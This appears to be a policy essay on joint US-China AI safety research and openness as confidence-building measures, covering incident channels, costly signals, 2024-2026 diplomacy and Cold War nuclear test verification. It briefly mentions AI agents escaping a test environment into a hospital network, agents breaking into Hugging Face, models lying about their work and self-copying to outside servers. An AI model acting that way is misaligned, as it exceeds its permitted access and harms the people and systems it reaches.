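# Joint US-China research on AI security, and openness about safety research, as confidence-building measures

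## What confidence-building measures are and how openness about research could serve as one

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), and they compete to build the most capable systems. People in both countries, including senior officials, worry that such systems could cause a catastrophe through accident or misuse. Neither country can be sure how carefully the other is working. Many researchers would therefore like the two countries to do some of their research on AI safety and security together, or at least to publish what each does alone. This research might be useful in itself, and it might also make each side less suspicious of the other. Diplomats call steps meant to reduce suspicion between rivals confidence-building measures.

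A confidence-building measure is a step rivals take to reduce fear and misreading of each other without giving up arms or advantages. It can be as small as a telephone line or advance notice of a military exercise. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2024), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, traces the term to the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states agreed to tell each other about their major military activities. Arms control, by contrast, limits the number, type or location of the weapons a state may have. The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement of each kind in Moscow in May 1972. The Incidents at Sea Agreement, signed on 25 May, forbade their navies to simulate attacks on each other's ships but, as the Federation of American Scientists points out, did not affect the size or weaponry of either fleet.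 The agreement they signed the next day limited their strategic offensive arms.

The line between confidence-building measures and arms control is not always clear. UNODA's *Military confidence building measures*, a list of ideas for states kept by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, includes limits on the number of weapons in use, which most people would call arms control, alongside hotlines and joint sports events. It also includes joint research centres for science and technology, so the idea of research as a confidence-building measure is not new. Puscas records that the members of the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, had a measure for promoting contacts between scientists, including exchanges for joint research, until they deleted it in 2011.

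Observers of the US-China AI talks disagree about whether the talks should aim for confidence-building or arms control. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would put some limits on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues that this asks too much for now. It proposes that technical experts from both governments regularly exchange testing methods, without concessions from either side, and that red lines and limits on model releases wait until such exchanges have restored a minimum of trust.

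### Working in parallel and working together

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) divides cooperation into "coordination", in which parties share a view or goal and pursue it independently, and "collaboration", in which they pursue it jointly. It notes that scholars use all three terms in different ways. Its example of coordination is the 2024 Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union affirmed a shared intent about how to develop AI but undertook no joint work. Its example of collaboration is a joint testing exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes. The American institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models.

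The United States and China could coordinate, for example by each promising to publish its own safety research, or collaborate, for example on a project where Americans and Chinese work on the same code. Collaboration shows each side more of the other, which also makes it riskier. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a partner could pick up sensitive information, or plant a backdoor (a hidden flaw that lets it in later) in software they build together.

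Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, recommends that the two governments take "parallel" action, a term MacCarthy and Schonander borrow. Each side would adopt a safety test because it considers the test worthwhile, not in exchange for the other side doing the same. This makes coordination much easier to start, but if one country quietly stops, the other cannot say it broke an agreement.

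### Safety, security and *anquan*

AI safety research is work on making AI systems do what their developers intend and on detecting when they do not, such as studying why a model lies about its own work. The part that tries to give systems the goals their developers intend is called alignment. AI security research is work on protecting models from theft, tampering and misuse, and on protecting other systems from attacks that use AI. Plenty of work belongs to both fields, including some evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, researchers in both fields want to know how well a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) can break into computer networks.

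Security problems also differ with how a developer releases its models. A company that keeps its model on its own servers has to guard the trained parameters. It may also try to prevent distillation, which is training another model on the first one's outputs to copy some of its abilities. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so there is no need to steal them, but users can modify the model without the developer's knowledge and remove its safeguards. Chinese developers release almost all their models openly, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, so Chinese and American security researchers may well work on different problems.

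Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. Food safety is *shipin anquan*, and national security is *guojia anquan*. A translator therefore has to choose whether to render *rengong zhineng anquan* as "AI safety" or "AI security", a distinction the Chinese term doesn't make. An American who proposes talks on AI safety may mean alignment, while the Chinese side hears a word that also covers cyberattacks, leaked data and threats to the state. Similarly, US officials may read a Chinese commitment to *anquan* as a promise about alignment when its drafters were mainly thinking of content that the Chinese government considers dangerous. Both sides can then sign an agreement that they understand differently, and later accuse each other of breaking it.

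When the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe adopted their first confidence-building measures for cyberspace in 2013, they identified the lack of agreed terms as a source of misunderstanding. They undertook to share lists of their national terminology, with a common glossary as the long-term goal. Puscas suggests that national experts do something similar for the key terms of AI safety and security. The work would be tedious but inexpensive, and neither side would have to reveal anything it wants to hide.

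### The list of 2023

In 2023 a team at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California held a workshop on which confidence-building measures would suit the large models then coming into use. The proceedings, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, are a useful record of what people in the field thought possible at the time. None of the authors who gave their names worked at a Chinese institution. They listed:

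- crisis hotlines, so that governments could ask who or what had caused an escalation
- incident sharing, on the model of aviation, where airlines report near misses
- model and system cards, documents in which a developer sets out a model's uses, limits and test results
- content provenance and watermarks, which show where an image or text came from and whether AI made it
- collaborative red teaming, in which several parties attack a model together to find out what it can be made to do
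- table-top exercises, in which officials rehearse a crisis
- the sharing of datasets and evaluations, for instance of requests that a model ought to refuse

Some of this was already under way. OpenAI had published a system card for its model GPT-4 that March, and companies were preparing to let the public attack their models at a hackers' conference in the summer. Since then, a number of frontier developers have published safety frameworks, which set out how they assess and manage the risks of their models. Several leading Chinese developers have signed voluntary safety commitments, as Bucknall and colleagues report. An industry coalition has a working technical standard for provenance. Public incident databases also exist, but in 2025 they still relied on news articles, and Bucknall and colleagues were still calling for a common definition of an incident.

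Evaluation sharing and joint testing have gone furthest among friendly countries. Besides the American and British exercise, an international network of AI safety institutes, which did not include China, ran a pilot test with software from two of its members. The closest thing the United States and China have to a hotline is the incident channel, through which their governments have agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents.

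A hotline is useful only if the other side answers, and Shoker and colleagues cited a recent case in which it did not. In February 2023, during the crisis over a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused a hotline call from the American defence secretary. Some analysts said it refused because it believes transparency and confidence-building measures put it at a disadvantage. If they are right, that belief is a bigger obstacle to openness about research than the choice of topic.

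### When an act tells a rival something

Outsiders can seldom check system cards, a weakness that matters for everything on the list. Shoker and colleagues note that in international security a developer may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what its model can do, so a suspicious reader in Beijing or Washington has little reason to believe a system card.

Political scientists use the idea of a costly signal to explain when an act informs a rival. It does so only if a careless actor would be less likely to perform it than a serious one. The name is slightly misleading, because what an observer can learn depends on that difference in likelihood rather than on the size of the cost. A government that neglects safety will pay for a lavish summit as gladly as one that takes safety seriously, so an observer can't tell from the summit which kind of government is hosting it.

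Suppose that one country wants to know whether the other tests its AI systems seriously, and starts out at 50%, no better than a coin toss. All the numbers here are invented. Its belief after seeing an act follows from Bayes' rule:

new belief = (prior × share of serious actors who do it) ÷ (prior × share of serious actors who do it + (1 − prior) × share of careless actors who do it)

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that an actor is serious about safety. If 90% of serious actors and 80% of careless ones would make a bare pledge to test their models, a pledge raises that probability only from 50% to 53% (0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.40)). If 80% of serious actors but 30% of careless ones would publish their test methods in detail, publication raises it from 50% to 73% (0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.15)).

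| Act (invented numbers) | Serious actors who do it | Careless actors who do it | Belief if the rival does it | Belief if the rival does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare pledge to test | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| Detailed test methods published | 80% | 30% | 73% | 22% |

The gap between 80% and 30% is plausible because a serious developer mostly has to write down what it already does, while a careless one has few methods to describe and specialists may notice if it invents them.

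In the example, one in five serious actors keeps its methods secret, perhaps because its government classifies them or because they are commercially valuable. The last column shows that a rival who sees this secrecy still lowers its belief that the actor is serious to 22%. Where observers come to expect openness, they will take secrecy as a sign of carelessness.

The result also depends on percentages that nobody can measure. A country that starts at 20% gets only to 40% after the same publication. The 30% will probably rise, because once detailed papers earn a developer trust, careless developers have more reason to produce them. If 60% of them learn to write a convincing one, belief rises from 50% to just 57%. How far belief moves also depends on the rival's own estimates of these percentages. An analyst who thinks the other side publishes for propaganda, whatever it does in its laboratories,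 will not be persuaded.

### What openness could make a rival believe

Believing that a rival "tests seriously" could mean trusting its competence, its intentions, or the accuracy of its claims. A country can trust any one of these without trusting the others, and openness does not support all three equally well.

Published research is best at showing competence, because specialists can tell a good test from a bad one by reading how it works, whoever wrote it. But proof of competence does not always reassure people. In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) examine what can leak in a Track II dialogue, where unofficial experts from two countries talk and often report back to their governments. They accept that states have sometimes steadied their relations by deliberately disclosing their capabilities, but they also list ways unintended disclosure can do harm. A rival may learn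 which weak systems to attack, or may act more boldly once it is less unsure of what it faces. A careful paper on how a laboratory measured its model's hacking skill will usually reveal something about how skilled the model is.

Safety research can also help whoever reads it build better models, so governments hesitate to share it. Shoker and colleagues were not very worried about this, because they held that safety and performance are separate streams of research and that countries could share the first and withhold the second. Guest and Williams, like Bucknall and colleagues, are less sure, and their doubts seem justified. Both give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's ratings to steer a model's behaviour. It makes a model safer but also much more useful. Such a gain in usefulness or power from a safety method is called capability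 spillover, and its size varies a lot between methods.

A rival can learn little about a government's intentions from its test methods. A government can test its systems carefully and still mean to use them against its rival, because it would want them to be reliable. Giving away something of value is stronger evidence, because a hostile government would be less inclined to do it. By that logic, the most convincing gift is a safety method that also makes AI systems much more capable, but officials on the giving side will try to stop that kind of gift.

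A developer can also describe an excellent test but misreport the result. The Biological Weapons Convention shows some of the problems with relying on states to report on themselves. Puscas found that members submit their forms irregularly, and that some may declare no major change while their biotechnology industries advance. Others make mistakes because they rush or because their agencies don't communicate with each other. A rival that compares the form with public information can't tell such a mistake from a lie.

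Verification settles such doubts. It means checking a party's claim about its systems or conduct without relying on that party's word. Openness about methods makes verification possible, but someone still has to do the checking. If a developer has released an open-weight model and described its tests properly, a sceptic in the other country can download the model and repeat them, though this won't show whether the developer keeps a stronger version for itself. If the model is closed, the sceptic can read the paper but has no model to test.

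## What the American and Chinese governments have agreed on AI since 2023

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in May 2024. Since then, their presidents have agreed that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and their governments have started a dialogue and promised to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. None of the published agreements provides for joint research or requires either country to publish its own research. The agreements still matter for both joint research and openness, because a joint project would probably need approval from the same governments, which have not yet settled what to call the technology or when to contact each other.

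### Talks under Biden

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at a meeting near San Francisco in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI. Delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares the meeting to "setting up the table". The two sides published separate accounts and reached no substantive agreement.

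That August, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, spent two days in Beijing with Wang Yi, China's senior diplomat. The newsletter Geopolitechs translated the Chinese press release in *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. The release pointed to a second round of AI talks, but none took place while Biden was in office. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue.

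When they met in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the clearest commitment on AI that the two countries have made to each other, but it is very narrow. An AI system could still sort the warnings that reach a president and draft the options, as long as a human made the final choice. Neither side had to disclose anything or change anything that the other could see. The Center for International Security and Strategy's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* records that an unofficial (Track II) group of experts has since used the Lima consensus as its starting point for discussing AI and nuclear weapons.

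### Talks under Trump

President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Neither government appears to have announced the AI "framework" that some websites have since claimed the two concluded in Geneva in June. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), relying on Reuters, still described the talks planned for September as the first on AI under Trump.

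Those talks took place in the United States in the days before Xi's state visit, as part of the eighth round of trade consultations. A spokesman for China's commerce ministry confirmed this in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). According to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the Taiwanese news site UDN, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and a Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the talks.

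AI safety is an unusual subject for trade talks. Bessent and He meet often and can get decisions from their presidents quickly, which the diplomats of 2024 apparently could not. But they also bargain over tariffs and investment, so either could treat a safety measure as a concession and ask for something in return. MacCarthy and Schonander want any further talks on export controls kept separate from those on technical risks, which is harder to do in a trade setting.

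### The two texts of September 2026

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments issued no joint statement afterwards, but each published its own list of results. Hong Kong journalists compared the lists in HK01's *中美成果清單比較* and found a good deal of overlap and no obvious contradictions. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) and Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) quote the American wording. Xinhua, China's state news agency, published the Chinese list in *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) and an English account of the AI points in *Urgent* (2026).

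| Point | White House | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| The technology | "super intelligence" (SI), on which the leaders are said to have agreed | "artificial intelligence", with no word of a new term |
| The talks | a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | a China-US dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Their subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "AI-related risks and benefits" |
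| Next session | by November | in November |
| The channel | a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | a "communication channel for AI-related incidents" |
| Military memorandum on crisis communication | absent | the armed forces will sign it as soon as possible |

Some of these differences are trivial. The Chinese foreign ministry, for example, has also called the channel "bilateral". The date could have mattered a little, since an October session would have fit the American wording but not the Chinese. Both sides called the November session the "next" one, so they evidently counted the September talks as the first.

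More seriously, the two governments now in effect use different terms for the technology. Trump told the United Nations on 22 September that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, and on 29 September he signed an order replacing the term in American usage, which a White House *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. Beijing neither adopted nor rejected the new term. Its foreign ministry said that China "respects the US side's wording", in the translation quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

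Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and no developer has shown that it has one. Someone who took the American text literally might therefore conclude that an accident with an ordinary AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) is not an "SI incident" and doesn't require a call. Trump's order suggests that Washington doesn't intend this reading, but it would still be better if the two governments agreed on a definition before an accident happens.

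Only the Chinese list includes the military memorandum, the most concrete promise in either text. American and Chinese officers were still working on it two months later, in November, and The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) attributes the slow progress to differing views within the US administration.

### Bessent's speech, Shenzhen and the missing session

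In October, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The post cited a person involved in the Chinese negotiations and set out what the Chinese side hoped to discuss in November. The two sides would first discuss how to classify and grade AI risks, then settle which incidents to report, how fast, with what information, and what should happen to a party that doesn't report. China also wanted more countries to take part in discussions of how to govern AI.

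Bessent said in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November that he expected the two sides "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. The aim was to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, but he warned his audience to have no illusions about the differences between the two countries.

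Bessent's promise of an exchange of practices is the closest any official statement by the two governments has come to research cooperation. If American and Chinese testers explained to each other how they measure a model's ability to break into networks, each would learn something about the other's competence. But the exchange could involve anything from a slide presentation to working code, and Bessent did not commit either country to joint tests or to publishing the methods.

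Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, carried by Global Times (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI always to remain under human control. Bessent gave a different account on American television the next day, saying that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he also described the rule as covering "major" military actions. These two versions of the rule are very different, because an air-defence system that picks its own targets makes military decisions all day, though few people would call each of them a major action.

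The understanding does not appear in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry did not mention limits on military systems. It also raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm every strike. Until that question is answered, the Lima agreement on nuclear weapons remains firmer than this understanding, though it covers much less.

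Trump also told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails", but gave no details, as NPR reported in KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Some websites have described this as an agreement on "minimum guardrails", but there seems to be no official source for that. In the same week Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He may see no contradiction, since a deal between two countries would not be global regulation, but his officials will have to work out what he meant.

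It is unclear whether the dialogue session due in November took place. UDN reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November as the date. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the session as upcoming. By early December, neither government seemed to have announced a meeting or a result. The delegations may have met without publicity, or the session may have been postponed, perhaps to the presidents' fourth meeting of the year, planned for mid-December in Miami.

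### How an incident channel would work

Both governments have said the channel will exist, but neither has published how it will work. Experts told the American broadcaster VOA what it would need. Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent escapes the test environment and gets into a Chinese hospital's computers.

The US government can warn China about an AI accident only if the company responsible notices what its agent has done and reports it. Companies have obvious reasons to wait, so without a reporting requirement the US government might well learn of an accident from the Chinese government or the press. Nuclear hotlines don't have this problem because governments own the missiles. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, therefore told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require the major AI companies to report serious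 incidents.

An official then has to decide whether the incident is serious enough for a call. Triolo suggests the trigger could be an agent getting into websites or other online resources in either country without permission, as happened in the United States when nearly 700 OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as the shutdown of a hospital. In the example, an official using Triolo's threshold would call as soon as anyone knew the agent was inside the network, while one using Chan's would call only if the hospital was seriously harmed.

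The lower threshold gives the victim time to act, but it also means many more calls, mostly about minor incidents, and a rival learns something from each one about the caller's systems and mistakes. With the higher threshold, the hospital will probably have noticed the attack before the call, and Chinese officials may already have decided who was responsible. A sensible arrangement might use both, with routine messages between technical offices for break-ins and an urgent call for harm. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, adds a higher level, at which both leaders should be told quickly if an incident affects the systems that control nuclear weapons or something similarly critical.

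The people who answer have to understand the message, and Triolo thinks this requires dedicated technical staff, who could sit in existing safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. CAISI would be an obvious candidate on the American side, though the Chinese counterpart is harder to guess. These staff would immediately have to judge whether a state, an individual or nobody directed an AI incident, which is often impossible to tell quickly, as an analyst at the firm Counterpoint Research points out in Lianhe Zaobao's *中美启动“超级智能”对话 美议员拟立法限制中国光模块*. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks it is unclear how either government could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

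To show that the break-in was an accident, the Americans could hand over the agent's instructions and a log of what it did. But the log would also show which weakness the agent had used, which the Chinese could then use against other hospitals, and it might reveal how capable the model was. If the Americans kept the log to themselves, the Chinese would have only their word that the break-in was an accident, and a government that had attacked the hospital on purpose would say the same. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

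In the first hour, the hospital mainly needs to know which machines the agent has reached and how to shut it off. The Americans could tell it that without describing how the model works. The two governments could agree beforehand on a short form with these items and leave the question of blame for later. That would limit the damage but do less to reduce suspicion, since a completed form doesn't prove that the government filling it in is being honest.

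The governments have not said publicly what counts as an incident, or whether a stolen model or a market crash would qualify. They also haven't named the offices at each end of the channel, set a deadline for the first message, or decided what happens if one side keeps quiet. They haven't made clear whether the channel would cover military systems.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want Washington and Beijing to talk regularly before a crisis occurs. Officers from the two navies already meet under a 1998 agreement to review encounters at sea and in the air. In November 2026 they spent three days in Shanghai reviewing how both sides had followed the rules that year, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The AI dialogue could review past AI incidents in the same way. Companies have already disclosed some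 of these, so there would be less to hide. The reviews would also help technical staff from the two countries get to know each other.

### Acting in parallel and agreeing on words

Matt Sheehan's parallel approach, in which neither country waits for the other, suits two governments that agree on little. They would then use the dialogue to exchange information and views. Bessent's exchange of testing practices fits this approach well. So does the modest aim of Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, who told VOA that the countries should begin by discussing how each sees the risks and what it can do about them within its own system. In Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposes that the dialogue turn next to what developers must do before they release a system. Each country could write such duties into its own law.

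Parallel measures have the advantage of staying in force if the two governments fall out. If China left the dialogue, an American rule on testing would still apply, as would a Chinese one if the United States left.

Parallel action works only for precautions that each country has reason to take alone. Whatever its rival does, a government has reason to require a test that delays a new model by two weeks and prevents accidents mainly in its own country. If a precaution delays a model by six months and protects the whole world, each government would like both countries to take it, but neither wants to take it alone and fall behind. In *習近平訪美｜華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*, Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state think tank in Beijing, describes the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma of this kind, in which nobody will press the pause button first. For such a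 precaution, the countries would need a bargain and some way of checking that both kept it.

Liu Chong, also of CICIR, has made a proposal that complements Sheehan's. He wants the two countries to share a vocabulary of risk without sharing their models' parameters. American and Chinese experts would agree on what "loss of control" means and how to grade its severity. This would make the incident channel easier to run, because an official could report a grade that both sides understood instead of arguing about whether an event was serious.

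Experts in the Center for International Security and Strategy's unofficial Track II dialogue went through scenarios to find out what each side meant by "loss of control", and discussed a framework for sorting AI risks into tiers. The governments will start with the same question if they follow the plan that Yuyuan Tantian reported. MacCarthy and Schonander endorse a similar recommendation from the researchers Christina Knight and Scott Singer that the talks cover both a shared understanding of risk and the best practices for reducing it.

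A shared vocabulary requires little of either government and is probably the best place to start, but it won't settle much by itself. The two governments can agree that a model that copies itself to outside servers belongs in the highest tier and still disagree about whether a particular model can do it. To decide that, they need a test whose result both accept. A developer that grades its own incidents will also be tempted to understate their severity. The talks would therefore depend on research to devise tests that an outsider can trust without seeing the model's parameters.

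Li goes further than Liu Chong. She proposes that the two countries gradually expand their list of areas for cooperation, including scientific exchange and the alignment of standards. This is one expert's hope, and the official lists from September contain nothing similar, but her proposal suggests that the idea is respectable in Beijing.

### Why sceptics expect little

Jay Kimmel, who has polled experts on what the two countries could research together, gives three examples of US-China arrangements that failed. China suspended several dialogues in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. These included the maritime talks, which resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. In February 2023 the Chinese military refused the American defence secretary's call during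 the balloon crisis. In September 2015 Xi and President Barack Obama pledged that neither government would carry out or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. American officials later accused China of breaking that pledge, which China denies.

The 2022 suspension is the most worrying precedent for the incident channel. A break-in by a runaway agent would look most like an attack during a crisis over Taiwan, which is also when Beijing would be most likely to cut off talks. The best protection might be to make the channel routine, with two technical offices exchanging messages every week. Suspending those exchanges would be a weaker political signal than calling off a meeting of generals. But this may not be enough, because the maritime talks suspended in 2022 were fairly technical too.

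The unanswered call in 2023 is slightly less discouraging because many AI incidents would differ from it. The American defence secretary wanted to discuss a Chinese balloon that his forces had shot down, so a Chinese officer who answered would have had to explain the balloon. In many AI incidents, the caller would have to do the explaining and would also know how to stop the damage. The other side would therefore have more reason to answer, even if it suspected a trick.

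Sceptics also suspect stalling, since a government can attend meetings to look responsible while putting off concessions. The first session came four months after the agreement in Beijing, and there is no public record of the second. Chinese state media and commentators, for their part, have argued that Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing its lead, and that it would tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway (Asia Times, 2026). The disagreement delaying the military memorandum is partly among Americans, so they should be cautious about blaming Beijing for every delay.

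The usual reply is that talks don't hold anyone back. The US Commerce Department, for example, restricted Chinese access to advanced chips again on 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen. Chris McGuire, the former official who would like the talks to aim at limits on AI development, told a panel that the thin results of September may be close to the most the two countries can agree on for now, according to VOA. He also thought that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and could serve as a confidence-building measure. The stalling objection is much stronger against proposals to wait for an agreement before taking precautions, and Sheehan's approach doesn't require waiting.

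A more basic difficulty is that the two governments can mean different things by the same word. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026), Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, compared the official accounts of the May summit. Both governments claimed to have agreed on "stability", but the Americans presented it as a package of deals and the Chinese as a doctrine for the relationship. She calls this ambiguity mutually useful, and it probably is when two presidents want to end a visit on good terms. In an incident channel it would do harm, because an officer who receives a warning has to know what the sender meant. That is the strongest argument for starting with Liu Chong's vocabulary.

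The replies are weakest on enforcement. The 2015 pledge came with no agreed way to check compliance. It also did not cover ordinary espionage, so an American investigator who found Chinese hackers in a company's network still had to show that they were there for commercial gain. Similarly, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the understanding on military AI, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. An outsider who watches a missile launch cannot see whether a person or a program gave the order. The records that would show this are in the command system, which no army will readily open to a rival.

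## American and Soviet cooperation on nuclear test measurement and weapon locks

In the summer of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's specialists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. The visitors needed to measure the explosion's power, while the hosts wanted to reveal as little as possible about the bomb. Checking a rival's AI without seeing its parameters poses a similar problem. In the early 1960s, the US government had also told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because Americans would be safer if Soviet weapons had them too.

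### The dispute over 150 kilotons

President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974. It limited underground weapons tests to a yield (the energy an explosion releases) of 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Nixon first proposed 100 kilotons, but his defence secretary insisted on 150. According to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, the higher limit probably won because it hardly affected the American weapons programme. Both are critics of American testing policy, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up its own measuring stations in the Soviet Union, so their account of official motives is partisan. They explain the measurements well, however.

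Both governments said they were keeping to the limit, although the US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990. The dispute was about whether the Soviets really were. American monitors outside the Soviet Union relied on seismic waves, which they turned into a yield in two steps:

magnitude = log(A ÷ T) + distance correction

magnitude = a + b × log(yield) + site correction

In the first formula, A is the height of the largest wave in the first few seconds and T is the time one cycle of that wave takes. In the second, a and b come from past explosions of known yield, and the United States kept its values secret. The site correction accounts for differences in rock. Hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs much of a wave's energy, while the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan lets more of it through. The same bomb therefore produces a larger signal in Kazakhstan, and an analyst who applies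 the Nevada formula without a correction will overestimate the bomb's yield.

The Americans had known since the 1960s that the Nevada formula could overestimate the size of explosions elsewhere. In 1965 they set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska, and the formula put it at 300. But when the 150-kiloton limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force began to report Soviet tests well above it. Its scientific panel conceded in 1977 that the estimates needed a correction, but chose one about half as large as the data suggested to avoid missing a violation, which made false accusations more likely. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations, though van der Vink and Paine found that all the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit under the best estimate of the correction.

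Officials also misread the uncertainty. They described the seismic method as accurate to a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defence Department witnesses told Congress that the Soviets might therefore be testing at 300 kilotons while appearing to comply. But the Soviets could not have controlled the direction of the error. A 300-kiloton explosion would have had less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or below, and about the same chance of being measured above 600.

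The monitors could have reduced the error by combining several types of wave. If each type gives an independent estimate with an uncertainty factor K, then Z types give a factor of K raised to the power 1/√Z. With K = 2, two types reduce the factor to 1.6 and three to 1.5. Combining wave types doesn't remove an error that affects every measurement at a site, such as a wrong correction for the rock. To correct such an error, the monitors needed to know the yields of some Soviet explosions.

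The treaty's original protocol already required each country to hand over the yields of two tests from each distinct testing area. But the exchange was to happen only once the treaty was ratified, and some senators would not ratify it because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields. The governments did not exchange the data until June 1988.

### A cable beside the bomb

President Ronald Reagan's administration wanted a different method, CORRTEX. A crew drills a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lowers an electrical cable into it. The explosion's shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments record how quickly it shortens. Analysts calculate the yield from that speed and the properties of the rock.

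The administration predicted in 1986 that the method would be accurate to a factor of 1.3 at Soviet sites for explosions larger than 50 kilotons in types of rock that Americans had experience with. It also called the method "direct", which was a bit misleading, because a crushed cable and a distant seismometer both measure how the ground moves. At around 150 kilotons, a one-metre error in the cable's distance from the bomb changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The estimate also depends heavily on which part of the recording the analyst uses. For a 62-kiloton American test in granite, a wide section of the recording gave an average of 110 kilotons and a narrower one gave 60. Analysts need experience of similar tests to choose the right section.

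The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*, a 1988 study for Congress, concluded that the cable would not be much more accurate than well-calibrated seismic stations. Administration witnesses called the study flawed but gave no technical evidence when a congressional committee asked for it.

Van der Vink and Paine suspected another motive. The cable can only measure a test that the host has announced in advance, so it can't catch secret tests, as a complete ban on testing would require. A former Pentagon official wrote in 1988 that some people in the government liked the cable for that reason, since work on it took time away from a complete ban. Reagan said he favored it because it was the most accurate method available. Both explanations may be true, and either way, the dispute over measurement was also about how much arms control the United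 States wanted.

### Nevada and Semipalatinsk

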